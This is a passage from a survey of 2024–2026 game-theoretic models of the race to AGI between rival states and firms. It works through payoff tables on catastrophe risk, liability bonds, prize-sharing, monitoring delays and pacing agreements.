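| 1,000 | 50 | −930 | −970 | −950 |

When c, the harm from a disaster, exceeds 20, mutual restraint is a stable equilibrium and a better one than mutual acceleration. But mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium however large c is. A state whose rival is already accelerating will bear that harm whatever it does, so it still gains 20 by accelerating too.

In the repeated version, the outcome depends heavily on how soon governments expect AGI. Suppose that, in each round before AGI arrives, a state earns 3 if both states are careful, 4 if it alone accelerates and 1 if both accelerate. The next table shows how large c must be to keep both states careful.

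| Chance that AGI arrives in a given round | If each state fixes its policy in advance | If one state's haste leads to permanent haste by both |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 0 |
| 50% | 21 | 9.5 |
| 80% | 20.3 | 16.1 |

As with reciprocity in Han and colleagues' model, retaliation works best when the prize is distant. If the prize has a 10% chance of arriving each round, retaliation keeps both states careful even if neither fears catastrophe. At 80%, they stay careful only if they fear catastrophe almost as much as they would need to in a single round. Abraham and colleagues hold the chance of arrival constant but note that it might rise as knowledge accumulates.

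### How a shared disaster cancels out

Tan starts from a state that is deciding whether to deploy AGI before its rival does. Let p be the probability of disaster and D the loss it inflicts on each state. Then the expected payoffs are:

- for the first to deploy: W(1 − p) − pD
- for the second: L(1 − p) − pD

The advantage of being first is (W − L)(1 − p), which does not depend on D, the loss each state suffers in a catastrophe. If the prize gap (W − L) is 80 and the risk of catastrophe (p) is 50%, the advantage is 40. When D is 100, the first state's expected payoff is 0 and the second's is −40. When D is 1,000, the expected payoffs fall to −450 and −490, but the advantage is still 40.

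Tan's full model adds a cost of deployment, which only the leader pays. States race to deploy once the prize is large enough to cover that cost, even though deployment may still have a negative expected value. Tan calls the range of prizes where this happens the "suicide region". The following figures use his formulas with a deployment cost of 10, a 20% risk of disaster and no payoff for second place.

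| Loss to each state (D) | States deploy once AGI is worth | The leader breaks even at | The two states together break even at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 | 512.5 |

If AGI is worth 20 and D is 100, the leader expects to lose 14 by deploying. It deploys anyway, because it expects to lose 20 if its rival deploys first. As D increases, the break-even point rises but the point at which states deploy stays at 12.5, so the region widens. States deploy in the same cases as before, but more of those deployments are expected to do harm.

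Sharing the risk can also lead states to deploy sooner. In the earlier example of a technology that becomes safer with time, suppose W is 100, L is 50 and the cost of deployment is 10. If only the leader bears the risk, the first deployment comes after 3.1 years, when the risk of failure is 40%. If both states bear it, the first deployment comes after nine months, when the risk is 80%, however large D is.

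The size of the disaster cancels out in Tan's model, but its probability still affects when states deploy, because a state that fails gets none of AGI's value. If the chance of success falls from 80% to 40%, states deploy once AGI is worth 25 instead of 12.5. Tan predicts that a limited AI disaster, a "warning shot", would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs. That prediction holds if governments learn only that disasters are worse than they thought. If they learn that their systems are more likely to fail, they should wait until AGI is worth somewhat more.

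A warning could even make a state move faster if it trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Suppose it believes its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance. Its advantage from deploying first then includes 10% of D, because it thinks it is preventing a riskier launch. With AGI worth 20 and D at 100, the advantage rises from 6 to 16. With D at 1,000, it is 106. Tan calls this the saviour premium. The government most worried about catastrophe may therefore be in the greatest hurry to deploy.

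In an article for the Lowy Institute in January 2026, Tan writes that Washington and Beijing are already in the suicide region, because both know that the technology is unsafe but each is more afraid of the other getting it first. In his academic paper, he cites the faster US–China race of 2024 and 2025 as consistent with the model, but governments that thought the danger was small would also have accelerated.

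### What the rival would do otherwise

Tan contrasts AGI with nuclear deterrence. In a nuclear standoff, a state that does not strike survives, so it compares a first strike with peace. With the numbers in the table, a strike would need a payoff of 37.5 if D were 100 and 262.5 if D were 1,000. In his AGI race, a state that holds back faces the same catastrophe from its rival, so restraint does not protect it.

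Tan's result depends on this assumption. He says he disagrees with Abraham and colleagues because they model the choice before a race begins, while he models a race already under way, in which the opponent's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred." His result therefore matches the last two columns of the first RAND table, where c also cancels out.

Most governments would be unsure what their rival will do. In this example, with invented numbers, a state that deploys today is guaranteed first place but runs a 20% risk of shared disaster. If it waits, its rival may deploy at once, with the same risk. Otherwise both wait until the technology is safe, and each has an even chance of being first. First place is worth 100. The table shows how bad a disaster must be before waiting is the better choice.

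| Chance that the rival deploys at once | Second place worth 0 | Second place worth 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 150 | 0 |
| 50% | 550 | 30 |
| 90% | 3,750 | 670 |
| 99% | 39,750 | 7,870 |
| 100% | no disaster is bad enough | no disaster is bad enough |

Tan's result holds exactly in the bottom row, but even a 10% chance that the rival would wait makes D matter to the decision again. In the left column, doubling the prize doubles the disaster a state will risk. Raising the chance that the rival deploys at once from 50% to 90% multiplies it by almost seven. Expecting compounding returns may therefore increase the risk a government accepts more by changing its beliefs about its rival than by raising the prize, because a government that finds the case for haste convincing will assume that its rival does too.

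Tan accepts part of this. If reliable monitoring confirms that the rival cannot deploy for a long time, he expects the leader to weigh costs and benefits again, including D. Near the end of the race, however, a laggard could learn from the same monitoring that it is about to lose, and launch an unsafe system in response. Fudenberg and Koh find that when each side can see the other stop, high shared risk makes the race a coordination problem.

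Tan's thresholds also leave out the value of waiting. The value of AGI changes over time in his model, but he derives the thresholds by comparing payoffs at the moment of deployment and leaves the best time to deploy for future research. So even where the model shows that a state would rather be first than second today, it cannot show whether both states would rather wait a year.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that cooperation depends on how the model represents the danger. In his single-round game between the United States and China, cooperation brings the most growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or preemptive strikes make the rivalry worse when added to the model, but existential and systemic risks that accumulate could create conditions for cooperation.

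### Liability and prize-sharing

D cancels out only if both states bear it equally, so Tan proposes a cost that falls on the leader alone. Before deploying, the leader would have to put money into a catastrophe bond or an escrow account, and it would forfeit that money if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong. The penalty has to come before any disaster because nobody could collect it after an extinction.

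According to Tan's formula, the bond must be worth 2D to align the leader's decision with the interests of both states. With D at 100 and the other numbers as before, a bond of 200 raises the point of deployment from 12.5 to 62.5. But in the formula, the leader forfeits the bond only if the AGI turns out to be unsafe, which has a probability of 20%. If the leader forfeits it for any uncertified launch, as Tan describes, a bond of 40 has the same effect on such a launch.

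Tan concedes that no company or state could post even the smaller sum, 2D, if D stands for the end of civilization. He considers the rule most useful for severe disasters that people would survive. A smaller bond still helps, since by his formula a bond of 50 raises the point of deployment to 25. He also admits that a leader might regard the forfeit as a fair price for dominance. States also have no common authority to hold the money.

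A bond also doesn't make second place more attractive. With the bond of 200 in Tan's formula and AGI worth 70, the leader expects to lose 14 and the follower expects to lose 20, so each still rushes to avoid being second.

Prize-sharing does change second place. If the follower receives a share S of the value of AGI that works, the share that closes the suicide region is

S = pD / (I + 2pD),

where I is the cost of deployment. With the numbers above, S is 40% if D is 100 and 49% if D is 1,000. At a 40% share, the states deploy only when AGI is worth 62.5, and at that point both the leader and the follower break even. At 50%, being first brings no advantage at all. Tan would rather set the share too high than too low, because a delay postpones benefits while a disaster may be irreversible.

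This is the strongest remedy in his model because it directly narrows the prize gap. Like the windfall clause that Bova and colleagues studied, it depends on the winner keeping its promise. If returns compound, a fixed payment will also shrink relative to the leader's gains, so the winner would have to promise a share of the growing total.

### When a careful state can still win

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues' *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (May 2026) gives a reason to be careful even against a rival that is certain to race. Two states compete to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in nearly every economically relevant field. Each either pauses, which the model treats as perfectly safe, or races, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if that state wins. A state that pauses is slower but may still win, in which case there is no catastrophe.

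The cost of catastrophe, C, is a multiple of the value of a safe win. Depending on C, the model has four outcomes:

- In "Preemption", both states race.
- In "Trust", each pauses if it expects the other to.
- In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard races.
- In "Safe Harmony", both pause.

The table applies the formulas in the paper's appendix to several cases. Racing gives a state a speed advantage of 0.15, so a trailing state can't quite make up a lead of 0.2 by racing. The parameter σ measures how much luck affects who wins.

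| Case | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level rivals, winner takes all, σ = 0.1 | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | – | above 8.9 |
| The same, but a safe loss is worth 30% of a win | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | – | above 5.9 |
| Level rivals, winner takes all, σ = 0.2 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | – | above 2.2 |
| Lead of 0.2, winner takes all, σ = 0.1 | below 1.4 | – | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |
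| Lead of 0.5, winner takes all, σ = 0.1 | – | – | below 4.1 | above 4.1 |

Reducing the winner's advantage lowers every threshold for level rivals. A pause is hardest to be sure of when the rivals are nearly level. In the first row, a state that pauses while its rival races has only an 18% chance of winning, so a catastrophe must be nearly nine times as bad as a win is good before the state will pause whatever its rival does. With a lead of 0.5, the leader pauses at any value of C, but the laggard may still gamble, as in Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model.

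Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. In their formulas, though, one of the states always builds it, and σ is the inverse of what Emery-Xu and colleagues call decisiveness. The finding that uncertainty favors a pause therefore applies to uncertainty about who will win.

Tan's result returns as the role of luck in the race shrinks toward zero. With level rivals and σ at 0.05, the chance that a pausing state beats a racing one falls to 5%, and C must exceed 53 before a state will pause whatever its rival does. At σ = 0.02, C must exceed 5,100. The threat of a shared catastrophe does less to restrain a state whose rival is racing as pausing comes closer to guaranteeing defeat.

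A pause in this model is therefore closer to careful development than to a halt. A country that stopped entirely while its rival continued would have no chance of winning, which puts it in Tan's position. The model also assumes that a pause removes all risk, which may make pausing look better than it is. The 15% figure for racing comes from surveys of AI researchers about very bad outcomes in general, not about how much danger a race adds.

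Roussel and colleagues think C is rising in the eyes of governments and the public. They cite expert warnings, the 2023 declaration in which 28 countries recognized catastrophic risks, and the safety institutes founded since. This evidence shows that more people worry about AI, but not that C has risen, because C compares the catastrophe with the value of winning, and governments that expect compounding returns have also raised their estimate of that value.

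What a pause accomplishes also determines whether the prize gap matters. In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, nobody gets superintelligence if both sides pause. Racing alone then pays only if

p < W/(W + D).

If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk of disaster is enough to make mutual restraint stable. Doubling the value of winning raises that threshold to 18%. The formula omits the value of second place because nobody comes second if nobody builds. In the RAND model, by contrast, one of the states always builds AGI, so a careful state compares being first with being second. An agreement that only delays AI leaves the gap in value between first and second place, while a lasting one can remove it, at least while both sides believe in the agreement.

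### Whether racing defeats its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the premises of those who want the United States to race. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. They argue that these premises make racing extremely dangerous, for three reasons.

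The first danger is war. A technology that could defeat a nuclear power would threaten that country's survival, so the country might attack data centers or chip factories before its rival finished building the technology. The United States could avoid this only in one of three cases. Its adversaries might not understand what was coming, but then there would be no need to race them. It might keep its project secret, but that is unlikely for a project of this size. Or its adversaries might think they could still win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety.

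Loss of control is also more likely under these premises. Katzke and Futerman think a country would need very rapid progress to gain an advantage over all other armies and AI systems, for instance through AI that automates AI research. Methods of control would then have little time to catch up, which on this view gives states a strong reason to fear winning. Katzke and Futerman doubt that gradual but sustained gains could put a country far enough ahead, because rivals would see the outcome coming and intervene, and the gains would spread abroad. Slow compounding would therefore give states only a weak reason to race.

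Finally, whoever controlled such a system would have as much power at home as abroad, so an American victory meant to protect democracy from China could end it in the United States.

Some of these dangers fall more heavily on the leader, so they do not cancel out in Tan's comparison. Both sides would suffer from lost control, but the leader is more likely to be the target of a preemptive attack, and the winner's own citizens face the domestic concentration of power. Losses specific to the leader work like Tan's private liability. In the example where AGI is worth 20, the leader is 6 better off than the follower, so it would prefer second place if it alone faced an additional expected loss of more than 6. If the prize were much larger, the private loss would have to be correspondingly larger to have the same effect.

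Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. Each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. (Their table prints these last two payoffs the other way round, which would contradict the text.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too. They therefore believe verification can work even if it is far from perfect.

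Their own worked example is much less encouraging. The United States sees a 10% risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would not build. The results differ because the table makes mutual restraint worth five times as much as racing alone. In the example, losing to China is already the worst possible outcome, so the government fears extinction no more than defeat.

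Arms control also requires states to reveal enough to prove compliance without exposing other military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect this to be easier for superintelligence than for AI in general, because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centers that are visible from outside and separate from ordinary uses. They acknowledge that more efficient algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make compliance harder to prove this way.

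### More competitors and more resources

With more than two competitors, each one's restraint usually does less to reduce the danger. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms spend a larger share on speed, and the risk that AGI ends in catastrophe rises. Above a critical number of firms, the expected value of achieving AGI changes from positive to negative for them, but they still race.

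According to Dziuda, a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins" (UChicago Harris, 2026).

A firm can expect to lose from a race and still do worse by leaving it. Suppose that AGI is worth 100, the risk of disaster is 20% and each firm would lose 1,000 in a disaster. A firm with no rivals would lose 120 on average by building AGI, so it would not build it. If ten equal firms all race, each expects −192. A firm that left while the other nine continued at the same risk would expect −200, so each firm stays. Two governments are in a better position than ten firms if restraint by one of them noticeably lowers the total risk.

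Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a firm can credibly commit to spending more on safety and moving more slowly, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them may gain. A public project that puts safety first could have a similar effect. Tan's model rules out the possibility that a rival slows down in response, because it treats the rival's haste as given.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Below a critical number of firms, it can also make the race safer, because the extra resources fund safety work as well as speed, but above that number it makes the race more dangerous. If AI's early returns gave every competitor more to spend, the risk of catastrophe could therefore rise or fall, depending on how many firms were racing.

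## July–September 2026: How actors respond to a rival they can observe

Rival states and companies can at least partly observe each other and change course in response. Work from the summer of 2026 examines such reactions in an experiment where people raced each other for money, and in two models by Fudenberg and Koh where firms observe each other's progress, sometimes after a delay.

### An experiment with pairs of players

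Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them as rival heads of technology companies. In each round, both players chose at the same time between safe development (one step forward) and unsafe development (1.5 steps). From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, and players who tied split them. Players also earned a few points each round, always more for the unsafe choice.

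Each unsafe choice raised a player's own risk of a setback. A player who was unsafe in every round reached the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group, and a player who was unsafe half the time reached half of it. Only a player who won or tied could suffer the setback, which wiped out all their points from the race.

The table shows the expected points of players who never change their behavior, and how often the real players chose unsafe development from the second round on.

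| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe alone | Safe alone | Both unsafe | Unsafe choices in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 | 56% |

When the maximum risk is 10%, unsafe development is the better choice whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, the game in the table is a coordination game. But real players could also mix safe and unsafe choices across rounds. In a nine-round race against a rival who is always safe, one unsafe choice wins the whole prize at a risk of only 10%, even if the maximum is 90%. This strategy earns about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for staying safe.

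Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished, and analyzed 338 players in 172 pairs. Before collecting data, they registered their predictions that players would be safer at 90% than at 60%, and that a player's general taste for risk, measured by a choice among gambles, would predict unsafe development. The data supported neither prediction. Players in the 10% group, which was added later, were more often unsafe in a simple comparison, but the difference is not significant in regressions that control for players' backgrounds. The groups also differed in makeup, with 69% of the 10% group coming from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group.

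The clearest other pattern was that players responded to their rival's last move. In a regression without interactions between the variables, the odds of an unsafe choice were 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one. A player otherwise equally likely to choose either option would have about a 70% chance of choosing unsafe after a rival did.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is much weaker. It comes mainly from one regression (p = 0.048), in which being a step behind raises the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, but only if both players were safe in the previous round. When the regression leaves out the player's first move, the effect is no longer significant (p = 0.113). In the simpler regressions, players who are ahead are slightly more likely to choose unsafe, though not significantly, perhaps because unsafe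 choices put them ahead. With so many patterns to test, a single p-value just under 0.05 could easily be due to chance.

Fernández Domingos and Han warn that their regressions show associations, not causes. Because every player had a rival, the experiment also cannot show how much more risk people take with a rival than alone. And the participants played for a bonus of at most £5 and endangered no one else, unlike governments facing a shared disaster. The experiment does support the assumption, made in Han's earlier models and in Fudenberg and Koh's, that how much players rush depends on what they see the other side do.

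Language models are no substitute for human players here. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, seven models played the same game. Models with similar overall rates of unsafe choices responded differently to their rival's moves and to being ahead or behind. Some could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the race or miscalculated their payoffs. Describing the same game in a different but equivalent way could also change their choices.

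### When a firm stops

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh ask how far two firms push a technology that becomes more dangerous as it advances. Both develop at the same fixed speed until they stop, and a firm that has stopped cannot start again. A disaster ends all profits for both firms, and its hazard rate depends on the more advanced technology. Once both firms have stopped, the danger is over, and each continues to earn profits from what it has built.

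Consider a firm whose rival stands still. The firm's present technology is worth V if it stops now. Another month of development raises all its later profits by a proportion g, which is worth gV. With probability h, the month brings a disaster that costs it V. (It also has to wait a month for its later profits, but it earns the current month's profit in the meantime, and these two effects cancel.) The firm therefore goes on as long as

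g > h.

A gain of 2% a month justifies a hazard of up to 2% a month, or up to a 21% chance of disaster over a year. This limit does not depend on V, so a government that doubles its estimate of what AI is worth would not go any further under this rule unless it also expects further development to bring larger proportional gains.

Compounding can therefore determine whether the firm ever stops development. Suppose profits start at 100 a month and the hazard is constant at 1% a month. If each month of development adds 2 to monthly profits, the proportional gain starts at 2% and falls to 1% after 50 months, when profits reach 200 and the firm stops. If each month instead increases profits by 2%, the proportional gain stays at 2%, so the firm never stops and a disaster is certain to happen eventually.

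When gains compound, only a rising hazard can end the race. The next table uses a hazard that starts at 0.5% a month and doubles every year.

| Gain from another month | The firm stops after | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 year | 8% |
| 2% | 2 years | 23% |
| 4% | 3 years | 45% |
| 8% | 4 years | 73% |

If AI speeds up AI research, the proportional gain may rise from month to month, and the hazard then has to rise even faster before the firm stops.

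A rival makes the gain from continuing larger, because getting ahead also wins customers. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm's profit is its market share multiplied by a value that grows with its own technology. If that value grows by 2% a month, and a one-month lead raises a firm's share from 50% to 51% (another 2%), then a firm that continues while its rival stands still gains 4% a month, so its limit is three years. But if both continue, neither wins customers from the other, so each gains only 2% a month and it would be best for both to stop after two years.

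Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends no later than this three-year ceiling. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice, find itself developing alone and stop too. They also prove that the race ends no earlier than the point where a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress. With these numbers, the more advanced firm stops after 30 to 36 months, when the chance of disaster has reached 34% to 45%, instead of after two years, at 23%. Rivalry therefore adds 11 to 22 percentage points of risk, even when the firms can observe each other and fear the same disaster.

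All of this assumes that stopping removes the danger. In the July version of the paper, Fudenberg and Koh consider a hazard that persists after both firms have stopped, as it might if the danger came from systems already in use. Stopping then only prevents the hazard from growing. With a discount rate r, a firm goes on as long as

g > (monthly increase in h) / (r + h).

Suppose the gain is 2% a month, r is 1% a month, and further development raises the hazard by 0.05 percentage points a month. At a hazard of 1%, the right-hand side is 2.5%, so the firm stops. At a hazard of 3%, it is 1.25%, so the firm continues. Firms that already face a severe risk have less future to lose, so they lose less by adding a little more risk. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect. Because of it, a warning about the danger of existing systems could prolong a race, while a warning about how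 fast the danger is growing would shorten it.

### Slow detection and doubts about the rival

When a firm stops, its rival may not notice at once. Until the rival notices, the firm that stopped falls behind and remains exposed to the risk the rival creates. If detection is slow enough, neither firm wants to stop first, and racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a very dangerous race. If their unit of time is a year, the hazard is 1 a year, which means a 63% chance of disaster within a year. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 50% a year, its rival's progress lowers them at 25%, and the discount rate is 10%. Measured in years of current profit, the payoffs are:

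- 10 if both firms stop now
- 1.18 if both race until disaster
- 0.74 for a firm that stops while its rival never does

If each firm is certain that the other is rational, an endless race is an equilibrium only when a firm takes more than 15 years on average to detect that its rival has stopped. With faster detection, both firms eventually stop, but each would rather stop second. If detection takes three months, a firm that stops first gets a payoff of 7.7, and a rival that continues until it detects the stop gets 8.9. Both therefore keep racing for a while past the ceiling. Fudenberg and Koh show that when detection is fast, the average extra time is of the same order as the detection delay.

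A firm may also suspect that its rival will never stop, whatever happens. The July version of the paper calls the opposite belief trust, and the August version calls it perceived rationality. In the example, with an average detection delay of two years, there are three cases:

- If a firm gives its rival less than a 9% chance of being rational, neither firm ever stops.
- Between 9% and 17%, there are two equilibria. Rational firms may all stop at once, or race until disaster.
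- Above 17%, a firm is willing to stop first if it expects its rival to race until it sees a stop. An endless race is then no longer a certainty in any equilibrium between two rational firms.

These thresholds are low because racing is so deadly in the example that even a small chance of both firms stopping is worth a risk. If the hazard is 0.6 a year instead of 1, an endless race is the only equilibrium unless each firm thinks there is at least a 38% chance that its rival is rational. Tan assumes that the rival will race regardless, which is equivalent to setting this chance at zero. A firm that believes this never stops in either version of the example.

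Faster detection can at first make things worse, even though it would seem to help cooperation. The next table compares what a firm can expect from each option, given the original hazard of 1 and a trust level of 8%.

| Average detection delay | Stop now, with any rational rival | Keep going until the rival is seen to stop | Stop first | Race until disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.48 | 1.45 | 0.89 | 1.18 |
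| 1 year | 1.48 | 1.63 | 1.06 | 1.18 |
| 3 months | 1.48 | 1.80 | 1.29 | 1.18 |

The second and third columns apply if a rational rival stops now. The last two apply if the rival continues until it sees the firm stop. With a delay of three years, waiting for proof is slightly worse than stopping now, because the firm would spend too long developing alone at high risk before it learned that its rival had stopped. An agreement to stop on a given date can therefore hold. With a delay of one year, the firm would spend less time developing alone, so waiting for proof becomes the better choice. Each firm then waits for the other to stop, and neither does. A firm is willing to stop first only when the delay falls to about six months, because a rational rival will soon follow. For delays between six months and two and a half years, every equilibrium is a race to disaster.

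The guarantee is weak at this level of trust, even with a three-month delay. Two rational firms could still race forever, with a probability of up to 60%. If each firm thought the other was 50% likely to be rational, that limit would fall below 0.5%. Monitoring and trust are therefore poor substitutes for each other when both are low, and a government that improves its monitoring only slightly may lose an agreement that worked without the improvement.

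The information in this model is about whether a rival has stopped. *Information Hazards in AI Races* finds that information about how capable a rival is can also be helpful or harmful, depending on how decisive a small lead is.

### Keeping pace with safety

In *Racing to Ruin*, firms can only stop for good. Fudenberg and Koh drop this restriction in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, written after Amodei's call for pacing in September 2026. Each of two firms can choose any speed from zero to full speed at any time, and can resume after a pause. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or how well institutions have prepared, rises steadily at a fraction s of full speed. There is no danger as long as neither firm's capability is above the threshold. If either firm's capability is above it, there is a hazard that stays the same or rises as the gap widens. The hazard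 continues during a pause until the threshold catches up.

Profits grow exponentially with capability, so the gains compound. A year of development at full speed raises a firm's profits at rate *a* and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate *b*. If both firms pace, they advance exactly as fast as safety does and run no risk. If both race, their profits grow faster until a disaster, which is certain to happen eventually.

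Whether they pace depends on how the hazard compares with two cutoffs. When both firms race instead of pacing, each gains extra growth of

(1 − s)(a − b).

If the hazard is lower than this, both firms do better by racing, and no agreement to pace can last. A firm whose rival will race in any case faces a different comparison. Its rival's progress hurts it whether or not it slows down, so by slowing down it gives up

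(1 − s)a.

A firm slows down on its own only if the hazard is above the higher of two cutoffs. Between the cutoffs, both firms would prefer to slow down together, but each races if it expects the other to race, as in a stag hunt. For a hazard that rises with the gap, Fudenberg and Koh use an average they call the effective hazard, which is the constant rate that would make an endless race equally attractive.

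| | Own gain (a) | Loss from rival (b) | Speed of safety (s) | Only racing below a hazard of | Only pacing above a hazard of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 6% | 3% | 0.5 | 1.5% a year | 3% a year |
| Larger own gain | 12% | 3% | 0.5 | 4.5% | 6% |
| Larger loss from rival | 6% | 5% | 0.5 | 0.5% | 3% |
| Faster safety progress | 6% | 3% | 0.8 | 0.6% | 1.2% |

If a government expects larger compounding gains from its own progress, both cutoffs rise, and it races at hazards that would previously have made it pace. A larger loss from the rival's progress lowers only the first cutoff. Each side gains less when both race, so they have more reason to agree on a pace. The second cutoff doesn't change, so neither has more reason to slow down alone.

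Faster safety progress favors pacing, because it lets firms grow faster without risk and leaves less to gain by racing. In the model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, better safety could tempt a state to deploy a technology it had been avoiding. It cannot do so here, because it raises the speed of the safe path. But when the hazard rises steadily with the gap, racing remains an equilibrium at some levels of risk even if safety advances almost at full speed.

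The discount rate matters only if the hazard grows as firms get further ahead of safety. If the hazard in the starting case rises by one percentage point for every year's worth of full-speed development beyond the threshold, the effective hazard at a discount rate of 5% is 5.0%, well above the second cutoff. It falls to 3.7% at a discount rate of 10%, and to 2.3% at 20%, which puts the firms back in the range where racing is also an equilibrium. An impatient firm gives little weight to the most dangerous part of a race because that part comes last, and so would a government that thinks only as far as the next election.

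Pacing is also harder to begin late. Firms already above the threshold have to pause until safety catches up, with no growth while still facing the hazard. In the baseline case, with a discount rate of 10% and a constant hazard of 4% a year, two evenly matched firms will wait up to 6.2 years. If safety would take longer to catch up, they race. At a hazard of 2%, they will wait at most 1.8 years.

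### Progress that rivals cannot see

AI companies often have more capable models internally than those they have released. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between developing a model and deploying it, during which rivals cannot see it. A firm that breaks an agreement to pace can race unseen for the length of the lag and build a lead. Its rival starts racing once it finds out, but the lead remains.

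When the hazard is between the two cutoffs, the threat of a race sustains pacing only if the lag is short enough. Below the first cutoff, the threat cannot sustain pacing at any lag, and above the second, it can do so however long the lag is. The table shows the longest lag at which pacing can last with a constant hazard of 2% a year, safety at half of full speed and a discount rate of 10%. The growth that two racing firms share, a − b, is 3% in every row, but the value of being ahead increases from row to row.

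| Own gain (a) | Loss from rival (b) | Longest lag |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 3% | 4.6 years |
| 12% | 9% | 1.3 years |
| 24% | 21% | 7 months |

The more a hidden lead is worth, the less time a firm can be allowed to build one. If returns compound in a way that favors the leader, disclosure would therefore have to come much sooner, even if those returns made AI no more dangerous.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress before deployment, for example to outside evaluators who work inside the company, as Amodei proposed. The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* are certain that their rival is rational, and they can change speed again if it cheats. Fudenberg and Koh also find that faster detection can destroy an agreement, but in that case stopping is final and the rival may be one that never stops, so it is tempting to wait for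 proof before stopping. Disclosure therefore helps most clearly between rivals that already believe each other capable of restraint. It cannot rule out a race on its own, because racing together remains an equilibrium in the lag model however short the lag.

### From firms to states

Both papers model profit-maximizing firms. Fudenberg and Koh mention states only in a footnote to each paper, where they say the results may also apply to competition between the United States and China.

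One difference favors restraint. A firm in these models loses its future profits in a disaster and nothing else, but a government would also lose citizens, territory or its own existence. If these losses are worth D, the stopping rule becomes

h < gV/(V + D).

With a gain of 2% a month and D nine times as large as V, the highest acceptable hazard falls from 2% to 0.2% a month. But compounding weakens this restraint over time. If V grows by 2% a month and D stays the same, V equals D after about nine years, and the acceptable hazard has risen to 1% a month.

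It is less clear that states would hold back when ahead, as pacing requires. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the leading firm may wait until its rival has drawn level, and then both advance together. A government that expects its lead to compound would, by waiting, give up what it was racing for. Being level is safe for the firms because one that speeds up can expect its rival to do the same. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which models states, finds nearly the opposite, that a race is most likely when the two sides are almost level. Each of those states chooses once and cannot respond to the other. So it matters a great deal whether a government could respond to a rival's sprint in time.

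States can also reverse a decision to stop more easily than a firm that has dismissed its researchers can. Fudenberg and Koh note in the July version of *Racing to Ruin* that the ceiling no longer holds if firms can resume. The threat to resume could keep a race going past the ceiling or make both sides stop earlier than they otherwise would.

Finally, a state has to restrain several companies at home while watching a rival abroad, and these tasks can conflict. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a slowdown that makes a country's own companies safer can raise the worldwide risk of catastrophe if the foreign rival keeps racing.

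## November 2026: Catch-up time, shared findings and verified pauses

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models both restraining companies at home and watching a rival abroad, assuming that AI speeds up its own development. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) covers rival companies within one country. Its companion, *Agreements Have a Clock*, covers two rival countries.

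The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field, which Gan calls the takeoff period. Progress compounds for two reasons. First, developers' computing power doubles every six months, although research has diminishing returns, so quadrupling computing power only doubles the speed of research. Second, better AI makes research more productive, so the same computing power achieves ten times as much at the end of the takeoff as at the start.

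A developer that puts half its computing power into capability research completes the takeoff in 18 months. By Gan's formulas, it would need 30 months if only its computing power grew, 32 if only its research became more productive, and 81 if neither changed. When both increase, progress is 28 times as fast at the end of the takeoff as at the start.

Each month of using a powerful system adds some risk of catastrophe, and so does each step to a more capable one. Safety research lowers both hazards, and a year of it at the usual level cuts the hazard at every later stage by 64%. A developer that hurries is exposed for less time but reaches the most dangerous systems knowing less about how to control them. At full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 75%, and three quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months.

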